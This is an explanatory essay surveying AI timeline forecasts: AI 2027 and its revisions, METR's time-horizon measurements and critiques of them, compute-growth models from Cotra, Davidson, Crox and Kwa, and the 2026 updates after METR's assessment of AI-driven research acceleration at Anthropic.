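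Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, after comments from a reader, Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 by the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 by the second. In the first method, the largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months. Lifland also replaced the fixed chance of superexponential growth with one that rises as horizons lengthen, which added five months.

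In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that a coding error in the original forecast had made AI's contribution to research rise too quickly. In their example, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder (SC) arrives. Halfway there, the factor should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. The error made the median about nine months too early. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

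In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

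The result for time horizons depends on which prediction one checks. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published with the scenario. That curve contained an error. They chose the categories and graded themselves, so their overall figure of 65% of the scenario's pace is a rough guide. At that pace, the scenario's year-long transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power to delay it further.

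### What METR measured in 2026

As AI improved, METR began to run out of tasks that were hard enough. Its revised task suite of January 2026 had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. In March, METR reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and for older models by less.

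Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, met the same problem in her forecasting. In January she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and she now guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though it might not be possible to measure.

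*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reported that time horizons measured with the January task suite were doubling about every four months. METR published its next update in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and had found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

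Two statistical studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that METR's doubling time is much more reliable than its time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remained untested.

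Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in about 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent speed in those years may come from using human time to measure difficulty.

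For forecasts of automated research, the larger gap is between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems a computer can mark, but this is much harder when people don't agree on what a good answer looks like. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR's researchers found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

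Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmark-based horizons overstate what models can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI with METR horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times too long by either company's figure. If the companies rated tasks by how long their own experienced staff would need, the difference METR found between newcomers and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18, but a real shortfall on everyday research work would remain.

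Cotra questioned whether the measure still means anything for tasks of several weeks. Two people cannot usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts, and most projects that take many months may be bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts. Measured horizons would then rise sharply, much as the superexponential curve implies. A colleague proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. Cotra thought that dividing up the work would probably not be enough, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

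## Why the two methods gave different dates

Cotra's 2020 model put transformative AI in about 2050, while AI 2027's forecasters, extending METR's time-horizon trend, expected a superhuman coder in 2027. These are different events, which explains some of the gap, but the AI 2027 forecasters expected the wider transformation to follow quickly. In the December 2025 post introducing the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of AI taking over coding. On that view, the choice of event explains only a few of the twenty-odd years between the forecasts. It could explain most of the gap for someone who expects factories, laboratories and regulators to delay the transformation by decades.

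### How fast effective compute grows

The assumed growth of effective compute made a much larger difference. Cotra assumed that after 2025, cheaper computation, better algorithms and higher spending would together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year (1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41). Davidson's original settings give about the same rate. Epoch AI later found that training computation was growing by a factor of four to five each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of three, so effective compute was growing by a factor of at least 12.

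Astral Codex Ten's retrospective gives Epoch's figure for growth in computation as 3.6 times a year and the total growth as 10.7 times a year. It also gives 3.6 times a year as the total growth rate in the older models. That rate matches Cotra's inputs only if it is an average that includes the rapid rise in spending she expected before 2025.

The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a trillionfold (twelve orders of magnitude) at each rate. This is slightly more growth than is needed to get from GPT-3 to Cotra's requirement for a brain-sized model with a medium horizon.

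| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | Astral Codex Ten's figure for the older models | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.7 times | Cotra's assumptions with Epoch's rate of algorithmic progress | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7 times | Epoch's data, according to Astral Codex Ten | 12 | 2032 |
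| 12 times | Epoch's data, as used to rerun Davidson's model | 11 | 2031 |

Faster algorithms alone remove 14 of the 30 years, and faster growth in computation removes another four or five. Cotra's adjustment caused part of the error, since the unadjusted rate from the study of image classifiers, about 1.7 times a year, would have given 24 years instead of 30. Matching a 2012 classifier was also an easy task. Later research found that algorithmic progress can appear to differ tenfold in speed between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

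Scott Alexander concluded in February 2026 that Cotra had been right about nearly everything else, and that correcting this one parameter would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. The arithmetic supports him on the growth rate, but it cannot show that a trillionfold increase is the amount required, because nobody will know that until someone has built the system. Agreement with other 2026 forecasts is also a weak test, since those could be wrong too.

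Alexander drew on a 2025 rerun of Davidson's model by John Crox, and wrote that Epoch's numbers had moved the model's date to 2030. In the rerun, Epoch's growth rates moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He based this on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's estimates of how much more effective compute the remaining tasks would need. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together gave late 2028. Crox also ran scenarios with different starting points and slower growth in spending, which gave dates from 2026 to the mid-2030s, and settled on about 2030.

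In the rerun, changing the requirement mattered at least as much as correcting the growth rate. Davidson derived the requirement from comparisons with the brain, while Crox used a rough guess about what existing AI could already do and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

A published reply to Alexander defended Yudkowsky's original objection to the whole method. Multiplying five rough guesses works well if each is off by a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. It fails if one of the guesses has no real connection to the quantity being estimated. The reply cited the evolution anchor, which consists almost entirely of computation by nematodes, as a sign that the reasoning behind the other anchors was unreliable too, even though the highest and lowest anchors happened to cancel out. This objection is reasonable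 for the training requirement but weaker for the growth rates, which Epoch could measure and where Cotra made her largest identifiable mistake.

### Gains that training compute leaves out

The reply also argued that Alexander had overlooked a change in how AI improves. GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent improvement came from letting models reason for longer before answering, and from reinforcement learning after the main training run. A time horizon includes these gains because METR tests the finished system, but a forecast based on training computation includes them only if the forecaster counts them as algorithmic progress.

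Alexander noticed that time horizons began growing faster in about 2024, but he thought the effect too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. One response to the reply put the gain from longer reasoning at about two years of progress, and argued that developers could not keep repeating that gain because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. METR's figures suggest a similar gain. Going from a one-hour horizon to one working month takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at the long-run rate of one every seven months. At the recent rate of one every four months, it takes 30 months, nearly two years less.

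### A model that combines both kinds of evidence

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model used effective compute, as Cotra had, but based its estimate on METR's trend instead of the brain. It mainly forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC), a coding AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI. The forecasters guessed how long a time horizon an AC would need, then used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. They estimated when a company would have that much from projections of chips, staff and AI's help with research. The model also covered the period after coding is automated, when progress depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

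With every input at its median, the new model put the superhuman coder (SC) in December 2031. AI 2027's time-horizon method had given January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with steady growth, so the new date was three to five years later. Most of the shift came from better modelling, and less from anything that had happened since April. Of the five-year difference from the superexponential version:

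- about two years came from AI giving less help with research before the superhuman coder arrives;
- about one year came from slower projected growth in a company's computing power and staff;
- about one year came from counting the computation that experiments need, where the old model had counted only labour;
- about one year came from revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow.

Feedback from AI research and limits on resources therefore each shifted the forecast date by about two years. These shifts are large for a forecast that looks only a few years ahead, but small compared with the 18 or 19 years between the dates produced by Cotra's growth rate and Epoch's.

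The new model still depended heavily on how METR's trend would continue. Daniel Kokotajlo found that replacing superexponential growth with steady growth moved his AC date from 2029 to 2034, while steady growth at the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon paper, raised a more serious objection in February 2026. He pointed out that changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value.

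Later evidence supports him. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the 50% time horizon at around 20 times METR's figure for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and at a half to a third of METR's figure for a random selection of tasks inside AI companies. The two horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the choice of which kind of task to use as the threshold changes the forecast date by about two years.

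Kwa's alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, does not use time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the larger model. Its central equation is:

rate of software progress = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is human labour, C is computation, S is software efficiency, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. L is divided by 1 − f because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computation contribute, and a higher β means that the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that raising it from 50% to 73% would take about 4.5 to 67 times as much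 effective compute.

The median date for automating 99% of AI research was 2032, even though Kwa had ruled out full automation and superexponential growth in AI abilities. Dates after 2036 required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. So an early-2030s forecast does not depend on METR's curve bending upwards. The result isn't independent confirmation, because Kwa based his model on the larger one and took many of the inputs from similar models. He spent about 15 hours on it and doubted that anyone could test it against the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

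### How the forecasts changed in 2026

Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main reasons. METR's new data led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

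By August the group preferred a different measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

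The advantage of using uplift is that forecasters disagree less about how much an automated coder (AC) would provide than about how long a time horizon it would need. But current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, which may well be an overestimate. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a current uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, while 1.2 gives May 2029.

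The forecasters also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. They found this encouraging, but acknowledged that they might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Their overall forecasts, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, differed far more in the late tail than in the early one:

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
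|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In November, a study of one company changed these forecasts more than any new time horizon had. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

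The public evidence for this is limited. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. The remaining evidence relies heavily on an index that combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The last figure may be lower because earlier scores understated Anthropic's abilities, making its later acceleration look larger than it was.

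Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development. They defined this milestone as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

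The forecasters got a date in the second half of 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated, and mid-2028 by extending staff estimates of uplift. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median was February 2027. These methods overlap a good deal, because several use Anthropic's own data and the last depends directly on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, which is much closer to what the forecasters had expected.

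Cotra also took METR's report as evidence of dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she wrote that extending the trend would put superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. She works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the unredacted version.

### The case for later dates

In 2025 Epoch AI published an essay by Ege Erdil arguing for timelines of several decades. He doubted that automated researchers could set off runaway progress on their own, because AI research also needs computation for experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, this limit delays progress by about a year, but that figure depends on guesses about how well extra labour can make up for scarce computation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reported that METR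 had found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding.

A slowdown in spending would also mean later dates. Crox estimated that computation for training could keep growing at its recent rate only until about 2030, after which each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation. In Kwa's model, growth in computation slows from 2.6 times a year before 2029 to 1.25 times a year by 2058. The slowdown barely affects a forecast for 2027, but it matters much more if AI has not automated most research by the early 2030s, because each further tenfold increase in computation would then take several years.

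Kokotajlo gave another reason for caution in December 2025. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computation they spent on reinforcement learning, and he expected progress to slow once that share could not grow much further. By April, the newest models were still on the faster trend. He also thought AI might lack two important abilities, learning continuously on the job and learning from as little data as people do, though he was unsure whether automating AI research required either.

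METR's report changed some minds outside the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, noted that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, but that there were still many sceptics. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI can do the research. In Davidson's model, the rest of the economy follows within a year or two, but that requires enough robots to build data centres and chip factories. Even if AI could design a robot in an afternoon, manufacturing it would still take time.
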